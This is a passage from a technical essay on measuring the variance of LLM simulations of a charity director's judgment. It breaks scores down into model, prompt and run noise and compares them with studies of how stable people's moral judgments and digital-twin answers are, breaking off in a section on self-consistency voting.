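Let the components for the donor question be 40 for the model, 20 for the prompt and 100 for the run, on the scale from 0 to 100. (This simulator is a little steadier than the one in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs instead of 15.)

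| Models | Prompts | Runs per cell | Calls | Variance of the average | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 + 20 + 1 = 61 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 100 | 10 + 20 + 1 = 31 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 | 3.9 |

Twenty runs spread over the cells give a lower variance than any number of runs in one cell, where the variance never falls below 60. The usual standard error for a hundred runs in one cell is $10/\sqrt{100}$, or 1 point, but the typical error is nearly 8 points.

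Within a single cell, the effects of the model and the prompt are part of the systematic error, because every run shares them. Spreading the calls across models and prompts averages out some of that error, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the models and prompts share, such as leaving out the director's promise to the board.

The formula assumes that the effects are independent and don't interact, so a given wording shifts every model's score by the same amount. This isn't always true. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 12% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to interactions between model and prompt, slightly more than the 11% from repeated runs. An interaction adds $V_{\text{int}}/(MP)$ to the variance. If $V_{\text{int}}$ were 20 for the charity, the variance would rise from 61 to 81 in the single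 cell, but only from 15 to 16 in the spread design.

The split also assumes that the models and prompts are samples from a wider set that the charity might reasonably have used. The size of $V_{\text{model}}$ depends on which models are in that set. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine judges score the answers of 42 systems, then left out a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate. On one benchmark, this raised the highest reliability that a single judge could reach with unlimited questions from 0.60 to 0.80. In a separate panel of open models, judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so four models from one company give less information than four independent draws.

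If the charity wants to know only what one model would output, it can drop the model term. A hundred runs with one prompt then leave a variance of 21. This is a narrower question, and the model's bias remains.

Four models also give only a rough estimate of $V_{\text{model}}$. Even with no run noise and normally distributed effects, an estimate of 40 would have a 95% interval from about 13 to 560. Small sets of prompts also give rough estimates. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies of a judge that always repeated its score for a given wording, with three wordings in each study. Each study produced a coefficient that would be 1 if wording made no difference. The coefficient averaged 0.865, but it ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 across the middle 90% of the studies.

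Some of these effects cancel when the charity compares two actions. If it scores both telling the donor and waiting in every cell, a model that scores everything ten points too high doesn't change the difference between the two scores. A model affects the difference only if it tends to score one action too high relative to the other.

Asking directly which action is better may reduce that leaning too. When Anand's judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, their disagreement about particular systems became very small compared with the real differences between systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the charity would have to ask in both orders.

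### Estimating the components

The charity can estimate all three components from its hundred calls:

1. Compute the variance of the five runs inside each cell and average it over the 20 cells. This estimates $V_{\text{run}}$, here 100.
2. Average the 25 scores from each model and take the variance of the four averages. Its expected value is $40 + 100/25 = 44$, because some run noise survives in each average. Subtract the 4.
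3. Do the same for the five prompts, each with 20 scores. The expected variance is $20 + 100/20 = 25$, so subtract 5.

Without the subtractions, run noise inflates the estimate of sensitivity to wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, tested this by sending a judge identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of the prompt was zero. With two runs per cell, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005. An unbiased estimate of zero must sometimes fall below zero. The correction also reversed the ranking of two judges by prompt sensitivity. The uncorrected figures were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3, and the corrected figures were 0.005 and 0.018.

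Those figures are for verdicts, so they use pairwise disagreement instead of variance. Suppose 60% of all the charity's calls end in approval, so two random calls disagree 48% of the time. If every prompt gives 60% approvals, all of that disagreement comes from variation between runs of the same prompt. If three of the five prompts always give approval and the other two always give rejection, it all comes from differences between prompts, and an operator who used just one prompt would see no disagreement.

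Lowering the temperature can push a simulator from the former pattern towards the latter. When Feng and colleagues reduced Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the corrected prompt component rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At temperature 0, a wording that slightly favours approval or rejection produces that verdict every time. Total disagreement fell, but most of what remained depended on the wording and on which answer came first, so repeating the same call could no longer reveal it.

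### Messing's decomposition of safety ratings

Messing applies the same approach to whole evaluations, in which language models rate many items. The error model describes each rating as

$$Y = \mu + \text{item} + \text{prompt} + \text{temperature} + \text{judge} + \text{interactions} + \epsilon,$$

where the interactions are between pairs of factors and $\epsilon$ is what still varies when someone repeats the call with identical inputs. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random samples, because the evaluator could have drawn others. Temperature and judge are fixed choices in this model, on the grounds that there is no meaningful population to draw them from. The charity's formula makes the opposite choice about models, which suits an operator who has no strong reason to prefer one.

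With estimates of these components, Messing projects how precise an average would be under designs that nobody has run yet. For $N$ items, and leaving out two temperature terms, the variance is

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{V_{\text{item×prompt}}}{NP} + \frac{V_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt×judge}}}{PM} + \frac{V_{\epsilon}}{NPMR}.$$

The main demonstration uses 141 responses from four chatbots to hazardous requests. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

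The largest source of variance was disagreement between judges over individual items, and this interaction between item and judge accounts for 44% of the total. The judges agreed fairly well on how many responses were safe but not on which ones. Reruns account for 28%, real differences between items for about 22%, and wording for about 4%.

In a benchmark, disagreements about particular items partly cancel over many items, but a judge that is strict about everything shifts the average. For a single question like the charity's, both kinds of disagreement are part of $V_{\text{model}}$.

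Stronger judges did not agree more. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 60.6% of the variance among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 23.8% among the original three judges. The small share for wording is probably an underestimate, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made them too similar. The percentages also depend on the statistical scale. A logistic model, which is better suited to a 94% safe rate, raises the 44% to 87%.

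Compared with one judge, one wording and no reruns, three judges and three wordings are projected to cut the standard error by 49% while using nine times as many calls. The full design, with five wordings and eight reruns, would use 120 times as many calls as the simplest design and cut the error by only another 3%. Doubling the number of items would reduce the variance by 38.7%, while going from three judges to one would roughly double it.

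Ordinary standard errors miss most of this because they reflect only the spread of items under one configuration. They were 43% too small for the safety ratings and 57% too small for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For ratings of political ideology, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time. Adding items can lower this rate further. In a simulation where prompt, judge and temperature had effects of similar size, it fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around an average that was still wrong.

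### A benchmark average and a single decision

Those projections alone seem to give the charity little reason to do reruns. Variation between reruns accounts for 28% of the variance of one safety rating. In the overall safe rate, that component is divided by $141 \times 5 \times 3 \times 8 = 16{,}920$ and makes up only about half a percent of the variance, so further reruns could hardly make the rate more precise.

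The charity is deciding about one action, so $N$ is 1 and the noise can't average out across items. With the components above, run noise is 100 of the 160 in a single call, or 62.5%. If the charity asked 141 bookkeeping questions once each and wanted only the average score, the same noise would contribute $100/141$, or about 0.7. In Messing's data, leaving aside the real differences between items, reruns account for more than a third of the error in one rating.

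Percentages of variance can hide the effect of model choice on a single case in the same way. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models played people with different levels of a trait and filled in questionnaires about themselves. The assigned persona explained 92% of the variance in scores, the choice of model 0.3% and the prompt 0.5%, with about 7% left for variation between conversations. Yet people with a moderate level of the trait scored 15.7 on average when Claude played them and 22.1 when GPT-OSS did. This gap of about six points made up little of the total variance because the differences between personas were so large. For a decision about one director, the charity should look at the components in points.

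Run noise also varies widely between questions. In Messing's safety ratings, it was about thirty times as large for responses about sex crimes as for responses about specialized advice. Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three wordings and five reruns, or about 450 calls. The charity could run one on thirty ordinary bookkeeping questions to learn how much its simulator's answers usually vary, but it would still need to estimate $V_{\text{run}}$ separately for the donor question.

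### One run per cell

The design with 20 calls, one in each of 20 cells, has a variance of 19, close to the 15 that a hundred calls achieve. But it doesn't let the charity measure run noise separately. After the charity removes the model and prompt averages, the remainder in each cell combines run noise with any interaction between that model and that prompt. Anand collected three runs per cell for this reason. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, has the same limitation as the 20-call design despite its 14,400 scores, because there was only one score in each cell.

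Suppose the leftover variance is 100, which could be all run noise, or 20 run noise and 80 interaction. The variance of the average is 19 in both cases, so the charity can still report a valid margin of error. But it can't tell whether more runs are worth buying. Five runs per cell would reduce the variance to 15 if the leftover is all run noise, but only to 18.2 if 80 of it is interaction. Even two runs per cell would begin to distinguish the two cases.

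In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, odd spacing and paraphrases to benchmark questions. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. They ran each version once, so some of that variance may have been run noise, and they describe the share they attribute to the prompt as an upper bound.

Repeated calls measure run noise only if each one generates a new answer. Anand found that the service handling the calls had at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the run noise look like zero. The response identifiers revealed this, so the charity should record them and check that every call has its own.

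### Prompts that ask a different question

$V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures noise only if the prompts are equivalent. Messing counts wordings as equivalent when they share the task instruction, output format and mode of reasoning, and differ only in vocabulary and sentence structure. Romanou and colleagues require that a change preserve the correct answer and the information needed to reach it. The charity has no correct answer to compare, so it has to check that every prompt gives the same facts about the error, the same selection of the director's emails and the same conditions of reflection.

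Suppose half the prompts have her reflect alone and the other half let her consult her treasurer. If the scores average 50 in one group and 70 in the other, the difference adds 100 to the apparent prompt variance. Averaging over more prompts would give a more precise estimate of the overall mean, 60, but that mean describes neither kind of reflection. The charity should analyze the two groups separately.

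Rewording a prompt without changing its content can have very little effect. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had three frontier models make clinical decisions and reworded the phrases that carried the ethical considerations. Fewer than 9% of decisions departed from the model's usual choice, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% found when repeating the same prompt. Reversing the ethical content of a case changed far more decisions.

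If a wording changes the charity's score a lot, it is worth rereading, because it may have changed the question. But the charity shouldn't discard prompts just because their scores are unusual, since that would make the simulator look more consistent than it is. It is safer to have someone check that the prompts ask the same question before anyone sees the scores.

### Variation in the simulator and in the director

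None of the three components measures the director's indeterminacy. $V_{\text{model}}$ reflects how companies built and trained their models, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects how the models react to wording. $V_{\text{run}}$ is the easiest to mistake for indeterminacy, but like the 12–8 split, it would also arise from a noisy simulator of a director whose view is settled.

Disagreement between models can be unrelated to any ambiguity that people notice. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) had seven models score 1,946 conference calls between company managers and financial analysts on qualities such as sentiment and integrity, with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and another 32% from models reacting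 differently to particular calls. If the models disagreed because what managers said was ambiguous, we would expect analysts to disagree more after those calls too. The paper found no significant relationship between the models' disagreement and the spread of analysts' later forecasts, or between that disagreement and trading volume or price movements around the call.

The spread between models also depends on their instructions. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared models' answers to 1,310 questionnaire items under different instructions. When the prompt asked the models to simulate a human, the variance between them was typically 61% lower than under a neutral prompt. The charity might get a similar drop by changing a sentence in its instructions, but this wouldn't change how settled the director's views are.

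All three components could be close to zero even for a divided director if every model always produced the same one of her possible conclusions. To find out whether she is divided, the charity needs answers from her and from people like her.

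## Checking the simulation against real people

In the worked example, repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a variance of 100. Some of that variance may reflect how much the director's own scores would vary. If she would score the disclosure at 55 on one day and 68 on another, a good simulation of her should vary too. The rest is noise that the simulation adds. The runs measure only the total variance, however many the charity buys.

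### What retests can establish

Let $V_O$ be the variance of the director's own scores over separate occasions of careful reflection. The simulation reproduces some amount $F$ of that variation, which can't be more than $V_O$, and adds noise $N$ that has nothing to do with her. If the noise is independent of the rest, the variance between runs is

$$V_S = F + N.$$

If the total variance is 100, 40 of it could reflect how unsettled the overseer really is and 60 could be noise, or the split could be 10 and 90. The scores would look the same in both cases.

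A retest, which means asking the same person the same question again later, gives an estimate of $V_O$. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$V_S - V_O = N - (V_O - F),$$

which is the noise that the simulation adds minus the real variation that it misses. Suppose retests of the director show a variance of 40:

| Simulator | Her variation reproduced | Noise added | Her variation missed | Variance between runs | Net excess |
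|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful but noisy | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Mostly noise | 10 | 90 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Right size by accident | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The net excess is 60 in both of the top two rows, so we can't tell from the retest what makes up the simulated variance. But at least 60 of the 100 must be noise, because the simulation can reproduce no more than the director's own variance of 40. If the runs varied less than the director, the simulation would be missing at least the difference. The bottom row shows why a net excess of zero is weak evidence of a good simulation.

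The make-up matters most for questions that nobody has asked the director. With the faithful simulator, an unusually wide spread on a new question suggests that she would be torn about it. The mostly noisy simulator's spread depends very little on her, even though both simulators have the same net excess on the question the charity tested.

The retest variance of 40 may overstate how unsettled the director's values are, because answers can also change when people click the wrong option, misread a question or learn something new between tests.

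### Disagreement and ignorance

A judge can be unsure how people would label an item because the people disagree about it, or because the judge doesn't know how they divide. More labels would reduce the judge's ignorance but not the disagreement. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate the two using only the judge's predictions and whatever human labels already exist. For numerical ratings, the variance of the next label $y$ has three parts:

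$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \bar\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[\tau^2] + \operatorname{Var}(m).$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is how much one annotator's ratings of the same item would vary, $\tau^2$ is how far apart different annotators' settled scores lie, and $\operatorname{Var}(m)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the annotators' average. Only $\operatorname{Var}(m)$ shrinks with more labels. If each annotator labels an item once, we can't separate an annotator's own inconsistency from disagreement between annotators, but Lail's method needs only their sum.

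When labels are categories such as approve and reject, the method treats the judge's prediction as a small batch of labels. A regression on the labelled items estimates how many labels a prediction is worth, using features such as how closely the item resembles others that people have labelled. If the judge predicts 60% approval and its prediction is worth five labels, it counts as three approvals and two rejections. The next label then has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.20 is expected disagreement and 0.04 is ignorance. Adding three real labels, all approvals, gives six approvals and two rejections. The estimate rises to 75%, and the variance due to ignorance falls to 0.02.

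Lail tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. Each die stood for an item and each roll for a label. Given a description of each die, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of 100 rolls and gave a confidence level. The method then combined this prediction with between zero and ten real rolls. Its estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the die's true randomness and −0.12 with the error in the combined prediction. Its estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.08 with the randomness and 0.66 with the error. The two estimates therefore tracked different things, as they should. With more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

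The judge's own confidence was useless as a guide to its error:

| What the description revealed | Stated confidence (0 to 100) | Judge's average error (0 to 2) | Spread across three wordings of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 0.53 | 0.0002 |
| A weak hint | under 1 | 0.54 | 0.0008 |
| The direction of the bias | 59 | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 0.0018 |
| Strong information | 15 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

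The top row is the most relevant to the charity. When the judge had no information about a die, it predicted equal probabilities for the three faces, and its answers to three wordings of the prompt agreed almost perfectly. A simulation with no information about the director could be just as consistent.

Lail's other experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The same judge predicted how the annotators would divide. Its average error was 0.458, compared with a difference of 0.158 between two random halves of the annotators, yet its stated confidence averaged 90. Lail then compared rules for choosing a tenth of the items to send for more labels:

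| Rule for choosing items | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But simply picking the items with the fewest labels did about as well (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1). This is because the judge's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every item in the regression, so estimated ignorance depended almost entirely on the number of labels. Lail's preplanned comparison used a slightly different ignorance score, which removed 12.7 units of error, but its lead over total uncertainty was not statistically clear. The tests on real data have therefore not yet shown that the method can identify which items a judge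 knows little about, which the charity would need it to do.

### Why a divided crowd is only an analogy

People can disagree with each other even if none of them is undecided. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a model to state a confidence equal to the share of annotators who chose the majority label. If three of five annotators find a remark offensive, the ideal confidence is 60%. That is a sensible target for a system that serves many people, but each of the five might give the same answer every time if asked again.

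Real groups can be closely divided even when their members choose fairly consistently. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked 52 people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one case, the choices split 53–47. Yet people gave their own most common answer 86% of the time on average. If every individual had been as divided as the group, that figure would have been around 60%.

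Lail's model also assumes that each annotator has an underlying score, defined as "the score they would settle on given unlimited care", and treats variation around that score as noise. Given the philosophical arguments, the director's values may not determine a single answer, in which case she has no such score.

The charity could still use the same arithmetic by treating each occasion on which the director answers as a separate annotator. Her retests would be the labels, and the simulation's 60% would be a prediction of how often she approves. With only one person, there would be no disagreement between people to estimate, and $\bar\sigma^2$ would combine her unsettledness with her slips. The charity would need retests on many questions to find out how many retests a prediction is worth, because the five labels in Lail's experiment apply to a different judge and a different task.

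### Accuracy divided by retest agreement

The most direct evidence about simulating particular people comes from studies of digital twins, which are language models prompted with a lot of information about one person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults who had each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and then answered surveys. In a version revised in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 reads that material and answers further questions as the person would. When the real participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

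Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this retest agreement. As Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, explain, a normalized accuracy of 1 means that the simulation matches the person's answers as well as the person does on the retest. Dividing the averages from the study by Park and colleagues gives these ratios:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap between the most common answer and the retest |
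|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | below 0 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is useful because a simulation shouldn't have to predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But 0.92 is less close to perfect than it sounds, because a rule that predicts the most common answer for everybody scores 0.75 without using any information about them. The best of these simulations closes two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest.

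Ratios can make a simulation look even better when near misses earn partial credit. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans, in four sessions that took about 2.4 hours in total. It measures accuracy as 1 minus the miss divided by the scale's range, so an answer of 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. When people answered questions a second time, their accuracy against their own earlier answers was 81.7%, and their simulated twins reached about 88% of that.

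In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. If people's retest accuracy on the new questions was again about 0.82, the ratio of accuracy to retest accuracy would be 0.90 for the model with no personal information and 0.77 for random answers. The average correlation between twins and people, which measures whether people who score high have twins who score high, was only 0.20.

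The simulations by Park and colleagues did better at telling people apart. With both interview and survey data, they agreed with the real person on 73% of the General Social Survey questions and with a generic simulation on 64%. The two studies used different models, personal data and questions, so it's hard to know which of these led to the better result.

Another problem with normalized accuracy is that a simulation can score higher by removing the director's variation. Suppose she would approve on 80% of occasions. Two of her answers would agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A simulation that also approved 80% of the time would match her answer 68% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of $0.68/0.68 = 1$. A simulation that always approved would match it 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of $0.8/0.68 \approx 1.18$. The higher score makes sense if the charity wants to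 predict her most likely verdict, but not if it wants to know how settled she is.

Correcting a correlation for noise avoids part of this problem. On survey questions with ordered answers, the best simulation by Park and colleagues correlated 0.64 with people's answers. The people correlated 0.76 with themselves on the retest, and two runs of the simulation correlated 0.99. Spearman's correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

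$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.99}} = 0.74.$$

This estimates what the correlation would be if neither side's answers varied randomly. The estimate is well below 1, so people's inconsistency can't explain all of the simulation's errors.

### Simulations that vary too little between runs

That correlation of 0.99 bears on the main question more directly than the accuracy figures do. Park and colleagues ran the simulations of 200 participants twice with identical settings and compared their consistency with that of the participants themselves:

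| Questions | Two runs gave the same answer | The person gave the same answer two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 95% | 80% |
| Individual personality questions | 91% | 58% |
| Choices in economic games | 87% | 53% |

On every set of questions, the simulation varied less than the person. Two runs gave different answers to 5% of the survey questions, while people changed their own answers on 20%. So even if every difference between runs reflected a view the person hadn't settled, the simulation would still miss most of the people's variation. Some of the missing variation is probably carelessness, which a simulation of reflection doesn't need to reproduce. But carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it, particularly in the games, where people were playing for money.

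The consistent answers in the games also predicted people's choices poorly. Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices on the two occasions. In another test, Park and colleagues gave the model no information about the person and collected 200 answers to each question. On average, 98% of the answers to a question were the same, as with the dice that the judge knew nothing about.

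More open-ended simulations can vary much more. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna play people with given characteristics, who answered surveys, held conversations and used websites and apps. Each model was run three times. Two runs agreed 74% to 92% of the time on whether the simulated person had passed a task, depending on the model and the type of task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement beyond chance was 0.46 and 0.47 in conversations and 0.63 to 0.75 on websites and apps.

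The charity's 12–8 split means two runs disagree about half the time, far more often than in any of these studies. The simulation could be adding a lot of noise, or the question could be unusually close for this director. We can't tell which from the survey results, because reflecting on a donor for three hours is a very different task from choosing an option in a questionnaire.

### Simulations that vary too little between people

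Variation between simulated people is separate from variation between runs for one person. If half of a thousand directors always approve and the other half always reject, a simulator that tosses a fair coin for each director would produce about 500 approvals, so the overall spread would look right. But over repeated runs, every director would approve about half the time, which would erase the differences between them. A simulator that always approved would show neither kind of variation.

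Most evidence that digital twins vary too little concerns differences between people. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Zhang and Ma also found reduced variance with several newer models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). In a vaccination scenario, for example, the share of twins who refused the vaccine ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across five sets, whereas about 45% of people typically refuse.

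People's answers vary partly because people differ from one another and partly because each person is inconsistent. The twins' answers could vary less because the twins are too alike or because each twin is too consistent. With only one answer from each twin and each person, it is hard to tell which.

In the repeated measurements by Park and colleagues, people's retest correlation on ordered survey questions was 0.76. This implies that about 24% of the variance in a single answer came from differences between occasions and 76% from stable differences between people. The best simulation had 0.87 of the people's standard deviation, or about 76% of their variance, and almost none of that came from differences between runs. The comparison is rough because these figures combine slightly different statistics, but it suggests that the simulated people differed from one another about as much as the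 real people's stable views did, and that most of the missing spread was variation within each person. The simulations from demographics alone had about 49% of the people's variance, so those simulated people were too alike even when compared with real people's stable views.

A simulation that makes people too alike would shift the charity director's simulated answers towards the model's default view. If that view favors disclosure, the runs might agree on approval even if the real director would be undecided or would reject it. The charity can check for this by simulating several other directors known to hold different views. If their simulations all approve about as often as hers does, the runs contain little information about her.

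### How often people change their moral judgments

Studies of moral judgment give some idea of how much a person's answers vary. In *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a study in which people rated whether someone should act in sacrificial dilemmas, where saving some people means sacrificing others, and then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% changed enough that the person no longer made the same judgment. Most of the changes were therefore shifts in strength, so the charity would see more variation in the director's scores than in her verdicts.

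*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared judgments about such dilemmas with answers to two morality questionnaires. All three were similarly stable, so the instability doesn't seem specific to trolley problems and similar dilemmas.

The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues has more repetitions. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, the same six cases appeared twice in every session, and the positions of the patients and their features varied to make the cases harder to recognize. Stability was the share of a person's answers that matched their more common choice, which is 1 minus the flip rate.

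| Type of case | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Average stability of one person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial cases | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Three controversial cases | 52.9% to 71.9% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

The average flip rate on the controversial cases was 12% to 14%. Some people never changed their answer on a case and others split their answers evenly, but only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six cases. The charity's simulated flip rate of 40% is far above the average but within the range of real people. That is reason to suspect the simulation added noise, but these results don't rule out a director who is that unsettled.

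Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether people were applying different standards on different days. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and used it to predict choices between all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Sixty choices are too few to fit a model exactly, so even when simulated choices always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions matched on only 88.6% of pairs. That makes 88.6% a better baseline than 100% for measuring how much people varied.

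### Quick answers and long reflection

These studies measure quick answers. The median time for a controversial kidney case was six or seven seconds, but the director is supposed to think for three hours. If her quick answers vary because she is distracted, reflection might remove nearly all of the variation.

Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that haste caused the changes. Average stability was 93.1% over all the repeated cases and 92.1% when they counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. On each controversial case, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average, in one case 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. People were also less stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. This suggests many of the changes came from close decisions.

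But nobody assigned people to think for longer. Hard cases take more time and also produce more changes, which could hide a stabilizing effect of thinking longer. Nine seconds is also too short to count as reflection. Rehren found that it was hard to explain the changes as people changing their minds in light of reasons, which gives the objection some support. If reasons didn't cause the variation, a process that consists largely of weighing reasons might vary by a very different amount.

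Reflection could also increase the variation. A person who answers quickly may use the same rule every time, such as always telling donors the truth. After an hour with the accounts and the board minutes, she may see a conflict she had missed when she simply applied the rule. Suppose the director's quick answers have a variance of 40 and the simulation's answers have a variance of 100. If reflection would reduce the director's variance to 10, at least 90 of the simulation's variance is noise. If reflection would raise it to 70, at least 30 is noise.

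Asking the director to reflect on the donor twice would not solve this. She would remember her first conclusion, and after three hours of work she would have a good reason to stick to it. Her second conclusion would then depend on how well she remembers the first and how much she wants to be consistent, as well as on how settled her values are.

### An experiment with longer reflection

A better experiment would have the same people reflect at length on separate occasions and compare the results with simulations of each person. For example, researchers could recruit forty people who run charities or keep their books, and give each of them six cases like the donor question, three easy and three hard:

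1. Before anyone sees a case, the researchers interview each participant and collect past decisions. They build the simulation from this material alone.
2. The participant gives a quick score for a case, then reflects for three hours with the documents in a random order. At the end, the participant gives a score, a verdict and written reasons. "I would accept either" is one of the possible verdicts.
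3. At least a month later, the participant repeats the process with the documents in the opposite order and with new names and amounts, so that the case is harder to recognize. Independent readers check beforehand that the two versions pose the same problem.
4. The researchers simulate each participant twenty times on every case, using each document order for half of the runs.

This would take 1,440 hours of reflection, which is expensive but feasible, and would produce 240 pairs of scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$. For each pair, half the squared difference, $(s_1 - s_2)^2/2$, estimates the variance between occasions. A single pair is far too noisy to use, since scores of 58 and 70 give an estimate of 72, while two scores of 64 give 0. If the pairs are independent and the variation is roughly normal, the average over all 240 would have a standard error of about 9% of the true variance. If the true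 variance was 40, the average would typically be within 4 of it.

The quick scores would answer the objection about haste, because the researchers could compare the two kinds of variance in the same people. The easy and hard cases would help to reveal what the simulated variance is made of. Suppose people's variance between occasions is 8 on the easy cases and 72 on the hard ones, for an average of 40. Both of the noisy simulators from the beginning of this section would average 100, but they would respond differently to difficulty:

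| Source of the scores | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 8 | 72 | 40 |
| Simulator that reproduces all of their variance and adds 60 | 68 | 132 | 100 |
| Simulator that reproduces a quarter of it and adds 90 | 92 | 108 | 100 |

This comparison assumes that the simulator adds equal noise to easy and hard cases. It may well add more to the hard ones, because small differences in the text matter more when the considerations are nearly balanced. The extra noise would then look like an accurate simulation of how unsettled real people are about hard cases.

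The random document order allows a check that doesn't need this assumption. If reading the board minutes first lowers people's scores by eight points on average, a faithful simulation should show about the same drop. With each order used half the time, an effect of that size accounts for 16 of the 40 points of variance. A simulation that shows no drop is missing that part of people's variation, however much its runs vary for other reasons. Someone who doesn't know which texts are simulated could also compare the written reasons, to see whether the runs that reject disclosure rely on the considerations that led the real person to reject it.

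Even a successful experiment would only show how the simulator performs on average for people like the director, and her answers might vary more or less than theirs. The charity can check this roughly by asking her to score twenty past bookkeeping questions twice, a month apart, with time to think about each, and by simulating her answers to the same questions. With twenty pairs, a variance estimate of 40 would have a standard error of about 13, which is small enough to distinguish 40 from 100 but not from 60.

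## Reducing the variance by voting, averaging and ensembling

If the director's retests suggest that much of the variation between runs is noise, the usual way to reduce it is to combine several runs into one answer. The combined answer is more repeatable, but it is more accurate only if the runs don't mostly share the same mistake.

### Self-consistency voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard way to combine chains of thought:

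1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample several chains from the same prompt instead of taking the most probable token at every step.
3. Keep only the final answer of each chain and return the most common one.

If chain $k$ ends in the answer $a_k$, the result of a vote among $N$ chains is

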